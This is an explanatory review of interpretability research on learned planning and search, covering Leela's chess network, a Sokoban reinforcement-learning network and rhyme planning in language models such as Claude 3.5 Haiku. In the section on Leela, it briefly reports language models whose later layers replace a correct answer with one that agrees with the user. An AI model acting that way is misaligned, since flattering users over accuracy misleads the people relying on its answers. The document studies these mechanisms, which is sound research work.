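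A fixed point can also be bad. If a system predicts that it will play A and then plays whatever it predicted, its prediction is always right, however bad A is. A commenter under Christiano's post explains that this doesn't happen in Go because simulated games end, and the rules determine the winner regardless of what the policy predicted. Leela is protected in the same way, because its search scores checkmates exactly and its value output is trained on the results of finished games.

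The version of Leela that most of the research concerns learned from searches guided by an earlier model, according to Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They consider this objective similar to learning from its own searches, but strictly speaking, the network predicts its predecessor's search.

### Three targets from one expert

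A network can also learn from a search it had no part in guiding. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, evaluate the positions. They then trained transformers on three different targets:

- **Action values.** The network takes in a position and a move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. To play, one runs it on every legal move and picks the highest result.
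- **Position values.** The network predicts the chance of winning from a position. To play, one runs it on every position that a legal move leads to and picks the worst one for the opponent.
- **Expert moves.** The network predicts Stockfish's best move and plays the move it finds most likely.

All three networks are predictors in the sense that they were trained to match data. The first two also fit the description of an evaluator when combined with the rule for picking a move, because that rule compares the values they predict. The third is closer to the table program in the board game, except that its table would have to cover positions nobody has seen.

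The largest action-value network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Few of those puzzles were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain that score. The network's teacher solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was rated about 400 points higher in a tournament between programs.

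Comparing the three targets fairly is difficult because the same games provide very different amounts of data for each. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so Ruoss and colleagues got 15.3 billion action values but only about 530 million each of position values and best moves. An advantage for action values could come just from having almost thirty times as many examples.

Leela's policy and value outputs can be compared fairly because both learned from the same games. When Ruoss and colleagues let each output choose moves without tree search, the policy output reached a tournament rating of 2292 and solved 88.6% of the puzzles. The value output, applied to the position after each legal move, reached 2418 and solved 95.9%. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training scheme Leela follows, showed a larger gap on the puzzles. Its policy output solved 56.1% and its value output solved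 82.0%.

This shows that Leela's value output often favours the right move when its policy output does not. It doesn't prove that values are a better training target, because playing by values requires about 30 runs of the network per move, while the policy needs one. Playing by values also amounts to one step of outside search, since the rules of chess supply each resulting position.

### Look-ahead inside a single pass

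The policy output solves most of these puzzles in a single pass through the network. The network could do this by recognising patterns on the board, or it could have learned to work out later moves internally. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that it works out later moves, using positions where recognising patterns was unlikely to be enough. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not.

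In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. The first move makes sense only because of the third. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move.) Leela represents each of the 64 squares separately, and attention passes information between them in every layer. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores at h4 before the rook arrives there.

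They first used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. They changed the board slightly, in a way that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced its activity at one square in one layer with activity from the changed board. If the correct move became much less likely, the original activity at that square held information the output depended on.

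Replacing activity in layer 10 at the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average effect was only 0.55 for the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move.

The second test removed a single attention link. One attention unit in layer 12 often carries information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Setting the entry for this link to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention entries, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the unit's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe could also read the destination of the third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind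 of probe on an untrained network.

The interventions changed the output, which is good evidence of look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several, so the results aren't evidence of search. They also chose difficult positions, so we can't infer from the results how often look-ahead matters in ordinary play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to later moves and to alternative lines of play. A probe could recover some information about the seventh move, though much less than about the third. Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square where the third move of one line would land often made the first move of the other line more likely. This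 suggests that the network processes both lines and that their later moves affect the probabilities it gives their first moves. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The network seems to develop candidate moves mostly in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of a newer Leela network into *features*, units that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the two most likely moves in a position, they listed the 100 features that influenced it most. On average, only 7% of the features on either list were on both. In positions with a clear favourite, switching off a feature on one move's list changed later features on the same list by 67.1% on average, but features on the other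 move's list by only 1.8%.

The network seems to assess each move separately, then compare them when it turns logits into probabilities. That doesn't look much like the outside search, where a good result for one move takes visits away from the others. Whether the network's process counts as search depends on how much interaction between candidate moves the definition requires.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

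Sandmann and colleagues read Leela's preferred move at every layer to test whether its output follows look-ahead when something else in the network favours another move. Finding look-ahead in positions that Leela gets right doesn't establish that it does.

The method extends the *logit lens*. Each layer of a transformer adds its own contribution to a running representation. Reading the network at layer 6 means setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the representation to the part that produces the policy output. The result is a probability for each move, as if the network had stopped early. These readings are partly artificial, because the output stage was trained on finished representations. But the moves are far from random, and they improve with depth. Choosing moves this way gives a rating of 609 after the first layer, about 1,000 in the middle, 1,670 at the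 next-to-last layer and 2,268 for the full network.

The preferred move often changes between layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the winning knight sacrifice leads at layer 6 with 27%. A losing queen check leads at layer 9, and a losing rook move leads at layer 12. The knight sacrifice then regains the lead and finishes with 88%.

In other puzzles, the correct move leads at some point, then loses the lead and doesn't regain it. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They found 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 solved puzzles, using filters much like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's remaining moves when shown the later positions of the winning line, which excluded puzzles whose continuation Leela couldn't play. Checkmate ends 45.6% of the winning lines.

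Some correct moves will rank first at one of the 15 layers by luck, so the team repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The destination of the third move was still unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. By their measure, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test this way.

To check whether look-ahead had produced the early solutions, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Removing the single attention link from layer 12 pushed the correct move out of first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the unit's other links. The 29.9% is a lower bound on the share that depended on look-ahead, because information about later moves can take other routes. For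 many of the remaining puzzles, we don't know whether look-ahead or a simpler pattern put the correct move first.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step. The final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, then puts another move ahead.

### A correct evaluation one move later

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move Leela prefers. Comparing these values would therefore nearly always have identified the better move, which makes the failure more surprising. The selection of puzzles may explain part of this result, since puzzles were included only if Leela could continue the winning line.

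However, these evaluations come from separate runs in which the network receives the position after each move. When it receives the puzzle position itself, its value output misses the win too.

| Average or median over puzzles | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at the puzzle position (mean) | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Chance of winning after the correct move (mean) | 75.6% | 88.6% |
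| Probability of the correct move, next-to-last layer (median) | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Probability of the correct move, final output (median) | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Share of search visits to the correct move (mean) | 93.1% | 95.3% |

A player who will probably miss the win in a position is less likely to win from it, so Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the two outputs agree. They averaged the value output's estimates after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities. For forgotten puzzles this gave a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The low value therefore fits the moves that the policy output favours.

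It fits the training games less well. In those games a search picks the moves, and it would usually find the win in these positions, so a good forecast of the result should be near the 75.6% that the value output gives one move later. In forgotten puzzles, both outputs are wrong in the same direction about what the search would do.

The last row of the table rules out the possibility that the policy's training target favours the wrong move in these puzzles. The target could have done so because it is a search result, not the puzzle's solution. The team ran the original self-play search on each puzzle, with a median of 861 visits. The search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and made it the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favoured the solution in nearly all of them. The final output was further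 from this target than the next-to-last layer's output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles.

### Steering against caution

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the correct line involves a sacrifice, and the first move is usually a check or a capture. Leela replaces that move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers cause the forgetting by applying a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

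To measure such preferences, they scored features of a position, such as king safety and threats, using hand-written formulas from an old version of Stockfish. They then calculated how much the moves each layer favoured would change these scores on average. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

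They then *steered* the network, which means adding a fixed direction to its internal activity. They calculated which direction would make the final output depend more on the opponent's threats, and added the opposite direction at the next-to-last layer. They chose the steering strength using a general set of puzzles, then tested it on forgotten puzzles outside that set and recovered 71.7% of them.

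This is good causal evidence that caution contributes to the failure, but a more aggressive network should do better on puzzles anyway, because their solutions are often forcing moves. On the general set, the network solved 519 more puzzles with steering and lost 129. The gains included 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than recover solutions that a layer had already found. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures were just proxies for types of move, such as captures and checks. Move type explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety measures worked better than move type predicted. They don't know how the network implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

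Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing a white pawn on g2 that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it there raised the probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but their explanation is much the same as the one reached by a different method on a different network.

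### What happens to each description

The predictor description fits the forgotten puzzles well. The policy output is a forecast of a search, and in these positions it is wrong. This may be because a forecaster without time to run the search should give some weight to the moves that searches usually favour, which in ordinary games may well be safe ones. On the solved puzzles, the last layer raises the median probability of the correct move from 46.9% to 79.5%. Training can preserve a step that helps this much in common positions even if it does harm in rare ones. These two groups exaggerate the contrast, since the team sorted puzzles by whether the final output was right. But the last layer also adds about 600 rating points in full games, so it helps overall.

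The evaluator description fits the full engine better than the network alone. In the engine, the search passes values back up the tree, and these affect which move gets the most visits. In a single pass, the network computes its policy and value outputs side by side, and neither feeds into the other. The policy logits determine which move is chosen, but they estimate search visits, so they often rank moves differently from the network's evaluations of the positions those moves lead to.

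Leela's network does much of what the search description requires. It processes several candidate moves, represents later moves and changes its output when researchers interfere with those representations. But the look-ahead is only one influence on the output, and a general preference for caution can outweigh it. Finding a search-like process inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar reports about language models, where a correct answer can be read from the middle layers before later layers replace it with one that agrees with the user.

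A wrong output is also weak evidence that a system can't find the answer. On the forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy output is always wrong by definition. Yet with the same network, the engine plays the correct move in 53.7% of these puzzles when the outside search is limited to 8 positions, 92.0% when the limit is 128, and 99.1% when it is 2,048.

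## A puzzle-solving network that builds a path

Leela's network learned to match the results of a search, so finding look-ahead inside it is not very surprising. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned from rewards alone, with no search to imitate, yet it represents the routes of boxes about 50 steps ahead. By studying its weights, researchers have worked out much of how it builds these routes, so we can ask whether the same internal numbers are best described as predictions, as values or as part of a search.

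### A network that does better when it waits

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 such levels. It received a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step. The network outputs a policy and a value. Training compares the reward that follows an action with the value output, and makes the action more likely if the reward was higher. Neither the training nor the network's design includes a model of the game or a routine for trying out moves.

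The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It carries its internal activity over from one move to the next. Each layer stores 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. Each number therefore concerns the matching square or one close to it.

The best version solved 99% of levels it hadn't trained on. Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, which gave them extra time to compute and improved their performance by about 5%. The team defined planning by behaviour, so a system plans if it copes with new layouts, learns from little data and makes good use of extra time. But a network could also use extra time to improve a single guess, so these results don't establish that it compares alternatives.

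In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and studied why waiting helps. In levels that the copy solved only if it first waited six steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. It also sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box, although each step carried a penalty of 0.1, ten times the original penalty. Making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with a wait of the same length, the network made the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most loops therefore seem to give the network time to compute before it makes a push it can't undo.

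### Reading the route from the network's activity

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to plan, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To find plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict that either event would never happen.

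Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer stores at one square. The team scored the probes with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. In the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe trained on the board itself scored only about 0.4, even when its input included the eight neighbouring squares. The box probe was therefore mostly reading an answer the network had already computed.

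Together, the answers form a map of arrows that usually connects each box to a target. The network seems to store the direction a box will move from a given square, such as "a box on this square goes right", rather than an ordered list of moves. When Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict the action one to ten steps ahead, probes that read the network's activity did only slightly better than probes that read the raw board. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues read similar maps on the hardest levels. Their probe gave the correct direction for at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

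Bush and colleagues also edited the map. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the activity along the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. Edits to the last layer made the network take the long route in 98.8% of levels when they edited the player's path and in 80.6% when they edited a box's path. Random edits of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. In the examples they show, the rest of the map changed to fit the new route.

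These results are good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker. In some examples, the map first shows a blocked route and later a longer one that works, but probes alone can't show why the route changed.

### How the path grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain the change by looking at the weights. They found that single channels already hold the arrows, so they didn't need probes. High activity in a "right" channel at some square means a box there will go right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which hold future moves of the boxes, the player or both. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

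The network builds paths with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new activity from the activity on and around it. It applies the same kernels at every square. Some kernels take the board as input and start paths by activating squares next to boxes and targets. Others extend these paths, forwards from each box and backwards from each target.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 8. A complete path between them has squares 1 to 7 all active in the "right" channel. In an idealised version, squares 1 and 7 are active at the start. Applying the kernels once adds squares 2 and 6, a second time adds 3 and 5, and a third time adds 4, which completes the path. Extending the path from the box alone would take six applications. The kernels that pass activity from one direction's channel to another's are weaker, so a path usually turns only when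 it can't continue straight.

Paths stop at walls because obstacles produce negative activity there. The kernels that extend a path also spread this negative activity back along it, and the path fades. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activity then spread back along the path and weakened the choice to go straight at the junction. A path grew in the other direction and joined the one coming from the box. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive, the network drew a path straight through it.

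They repeated this edit in 512 levels, at moments when part of a path was about to collapse next to a square with negative activity. It prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The rate may be lower for short-term channels because they also use negative activity to choose between directions.

The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at each square. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but within two steps the one with slightly stronger activation had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels responsible, both routes stayed active. The player's channels copy the winning path, shifted to the squares from which the player has to push. A last group of channels selects the direction marked at the player's current square, and this becomes the next move.

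The team found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They also used their account to repair a failure, which is good evidence for the account. The original network can't solve zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the activity fades along very long paths. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 allowed it to solve such levels up to 25 by 25. But the account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen route, and 21 channels have no clear meaning.

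### Removing and editing the channels

To test how much the path channels matter, the 2025 team erased what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Part of this gap is because there are more path channels, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the route information the network needs from earlier steps is therefore in the path channels.

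In a second test on 10,000 moves, the researchers edited channels to change the action the network was about to take.

| What the researchers edited | Moves redirected (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, copied to all squares | 99.7 |
| Next-move channels, at the player's square | 98.9 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Player path channels | 53.2 |
| Box directions found by a probe | 82.5 |
| Player directions found by a probe | 20.7 |

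The first two rows are unsurprising because those channels come just before the output. The score for player paths is fairly low partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where the player was pushing one.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from the last four rows that probes pick up activity that predicts moves without causing them. The difference is large for the player's path but within the margin of error for the boxes. The probe figures are the 2024 study's best-case results, which count an edit as a success if it could push the box in any of the alternative directions without getting it stuck. Averaged over all edits, the probes redirected only 49.3% of box moves and 7.1% of player moves. The 2025 test also accepted any alternative action, so the best-case figures are the fairer comparison.

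### Predictions that the network acts on

Path channels predict the network's own moves long in advance. Unlike a weather forecast, they also influence what they predict, since changing a path channel changes the move. They are accurate largely because the network acts on them. Training shaped the channels only through rewards and never compared them with later moves.

This resembles the self-fulfilling beliefs described in *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, but the network doesn't settle on just any prediction that it could make true, because boxes, targets and walls keep reshaping the map. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to impose a roundabout route on an almost empty level. The network followed it for four steps. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network computed a simpler route and took it.

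Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that reading future actions from a network's activity is also weak evidence of planning. They trained several agents on Sokoban, including MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of the game and runs a tree search on it, as Leela does with the rules of chess. A separate network then predicted each agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as right only if it got all five. For MuZero, the network was right 40% of the time when it saw only the board and the current action, and 87% when it also saw the line of play that MuZero's search had visited most.

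The other agents had no explicit plans, so the predictor received their internal activity instead. This moderately improved predictions for the network of Guez and colleagues, but also for one that Chung and colleagues had classed as non-planning. They suggest that the activity may either contain plans or simply describe the board in a form that is easier to learn from.

The experiment probably underestimates how much the Sokoban network represents. Its copy of the network trained for 25 million steps, compared with 250 million for Bush and colleagues' copy and 2 billion for the one in the 2024 study. The predictor would have to translate the Sokoban network's map into a list of actions, whereas MuZero's plan was already such a list. The "non-planning" network may also have had plans. Researchers in the 2024 study decoded future box moves with an F1 score of 0.845 from another network that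 had no memory between moves.

### Values that leave out the cost of a step

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues suggested that activity in the path channels resembles a Q-value. Targets produce positive activity and obstacles produce negative activity, both of which spread along the path, and the network usually picks the direction with the most activity at a square. This roughly fits the description of an evaluator, because the activity ranks the possible directions and changing it changes the output.

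However, a Q-value includes all future rewards, and in this version of the game every step reduces the reward by 0.1. The team tested whether the channels reflect this in a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Taking the longer route reduces the total reward by at least 0.6 more, over half the reward for putting the box on the target. The researchers set the network's starting activity so that both routes were drawn except for the last two squares. The network took the longer route, because that path reached the target with stronger activity. When they left three squares undrawn on the longer route and two on the shorter, it took the shorter one.

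So the activity doesn't record the length of a path. In ordinary play, both paths grow from nothing and the shorter one usually connects first, so the network usually takes it. Its preference for short paths comes from how quickly paths grow, though someone who only watched it play would conclude that it gives short paths a higher score.

The network's value output probably takes length into account. In the 2024 study, a probe recovered this output almost perfectly from activity across the whole board, and the researchers suspect that the network counts the squares the player will step on. But, as in Leela, the value is a separate output and isn't used to choose moves.

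A number in a path channel also differs from a Q-value in that it applies to one square and one direction, rather than to an action in a whole position with all four boxes in their places. It seems to measure whether a move there is part of a workable route, which matters for reward but isn't an estimate of it. This supports the evaluator description only in a weak sense, because the network's scores affect what it does but don't estimate expected reward.

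### Whether whole routes compete

The 2024 study defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. The researchers looked for separate values for separate plans and found none. They also saw no sign that the network represents two plans at the same time. The number of waiting steps a level required was largely unrelated to how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

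The later results remove one of these reasons. Two complete routes can be active at once, and suppression between channels leaves only one. The network also drops partial routes that run into walls, which is a simple way of evaluating them.

The network still hasn't been shown to give each route a score. The routes compete at single squares, such as the one where the box is standing. Activity there has travelled along the route, so it contains some information about what lies ahead. But it also depends on the route's direction and on how many turns the route has, because the kernels for turning are weaker. In the level with two equally good routes, the network chose the one that started downwards because its "down" channels reinforce themselves more strongly than its "right" channels.

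Not every search needs such scores. Breadth-first search, a textbook method for solving mazes, spreads out from the start one square at a time until it reaches the goal. It doesn't need to compare the lengths of complete routes, because the first route to reach the goal is a shortest one. The Sokoban network does something similar from both ends, so a computer scientist could reasonably say that it searches. But the search description also requires scored candidates, and the network meets that condition only if activity at a fork counts as a score for everything beyond it.

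### The claim to have found a learned optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and claim that their network settles whether mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier post about the replicated network, had already called it a mesa-optimizer. The 2025 paper describes a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The claim is reasonable by this loose definition, because the network builds routes to the targets, changes them when they are blocked and then follows them.

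Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it's hard to say where that would be in this network. The value output comes closest to the reward used in training, but the path channels determine the route, and they leave out the penalty for each step. The 2025 paper treats this omission as a harmless difference between the learned objective and the training reward. Another interpretation is that no single part of the network represents an objective, and that its goal-directed behaviour comes from the target detectors, kernels and suppression working together.

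A defender of the claim could reply that the objective is to connect every box to a target, and that the channels marking the targets represent it. Researchers could test this by editing those channels to mark an empty square as a target. If the network then rebuilt its whole map towards that square, it would be representing the objective separately from its routes, as the strict definition requires. The nearest test in the 2024 study was less direct. The researchers edited the activity that predicts which target the player will fill next, and this changed the network's moves as intended only 4.6% of the time.

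## A language model that picks its rhyme early

The Sokoban network marks a box's route long before it pushes the box. A language model writing rhyming verse could also plan ahead, by picking the rhyme for the end of a line first and choosing words that lead to it, or it could improvise, writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end. In the best-known case, a model had two possible rhymes active before it wrote the first word of the line.

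### "Rabbit" before the line begins

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model made by Anthropic. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvised.

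To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers built a *replacement model*, whose 30 million features approximately reproduce the outputs of Haiku's feed-forward layers. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and ultimately to the output word. Because the resulting map, called an attribution graph, describes the replacement model rather than Haiku itself, they tested the main conclusions they drew from it by suppressing or adding features in Haiku.

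The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line began, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features that are usually active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

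They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", at one position at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to "green" but doesn't rhyme with "light".

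These experiments are good evidence that Haiku can plan a line, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the replacement model lacks some features or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The test of different positions used a single poem.

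### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned the Haiku findings into a definition of planning with two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a word causes the model to output that word later, beyond the next token. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" before the name whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning only.

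They looked for both kinds in five models from the open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" because the next word is "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could find the answer. In a similar task, they could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

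The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The features had almost no effect on "a", probably because "a" is the default. To test whether the features affected "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen. The effect became much weaker, which suggests that the features for the planned word act partly through other features that select the article.

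This is planning one word ahead. Couplets require planning further ahead, and the results for them were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model found a perfect rhyme for about 60% of first lines. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning.

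To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written under this steering and from the original lines, then had the steered model complete both. If the model had written its line towards the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often when completing that line than when completing the original. It produced the rhyme about equally often for both.

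Partway through the second line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. This is closer to looking up a rhyme when it is needed than to writing towards one. It still counts as forward planning, because activity in the first line causes a word much later. Forward planning is therefore an easy condition to meet, since any stored fact about the first line could qualify if the model uses it later. Backward planning is much better evidence that the model picked its rhyme early.

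A few couplets showed planning over a short phrase. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When researchers added such features while models continued ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fitted the feature's word, and larger models did so more often. The effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers steered the models.

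### Why the studies disagree

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, report planning in all 23 open models they tested, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the "grab it" line to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and concluded that it improvises. Both groups tested Gemma 2 2B, so at least some of the disagreement must come from differences between their tests.

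Maar and colleagues averaged a model's activity at the end of many first lines from one rhyme family, such as words that rhyme with "rain", and subtracted the average for another family. They then added 1.5 times the difference while the model processed a new first line. With this change, most models produced rhymes from the first family about as often as they normally rhymed.

To test for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the model could infer the rhyme only from the rest of the second line. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a new rhyme family, the models chose words from that family at similar rates.

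This test can detect weaker planning than Hanna and Ameisen's, in which the model still had the steered first line available and could find the rhyme however badly the second line prepared for it. But the test by Maar and colleagues doesn't measure how early the model starts shaping a line to fit its rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention units that carry the rhyme into the second line, and these mostly affect the output near the end of the line. For example, one line began "And stood for years, enduring". The model normally finished it with "every trick", to rhyme with "brick", but when steered it finished with "sun and rain". A model that shapes only its last few words would pass the test, which is compatible with the short phrases Hanna and Ameisen found.

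Nainani and colleagues set a stricter test. To pass, a feature must promote one particular later word, and suppressing it early must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word. No feature passed when Gemma 2 2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The model also had features for sounds such as "et", but a plan to end on a particular sound would fail this test because it doesn't specify a word. Both studies can therefore be right about Gemma 2 2B, since it may carry a sound forward and adjust its final phrase without choosing "habit" in advance.

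One poem is also a small sample, and the same model doesn't always behave the same way. When Nainani and colleagues applied their test to 60 programming tasks, they could classify 24 of them. The model planned in 13 of those and improvised in 11.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also looked for where a model stores the rhyme. They ran models on pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the activity at one position from one run into the other and counted how often the second line rhymed with the ending from the first run. The table gives results for copying all layers at once.

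| Model | Copied at the last word (%) | Copied at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Ma and Rui found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma 3 27B used that information. Maar and colleagues found strong effects at the line break in Gemma 3 27B and in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, so the two studies' results are largely consistent about where the effects occur.

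The location of a change matters because activity at the last word of the first line partly represents that word. Changing it is much like replacing "fright" with "fear" in the prompt, and any model that can rhyme will respond to that, whether or not it plans. An effect at the line break is better evidence of preparation, though the activity there may still carry only the sound of the first line's last word. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the line-break effect to five attention units that carry information from the last word to the line break. Haiku had features for particular new words at the line break, which is stronger evidence of a choice.

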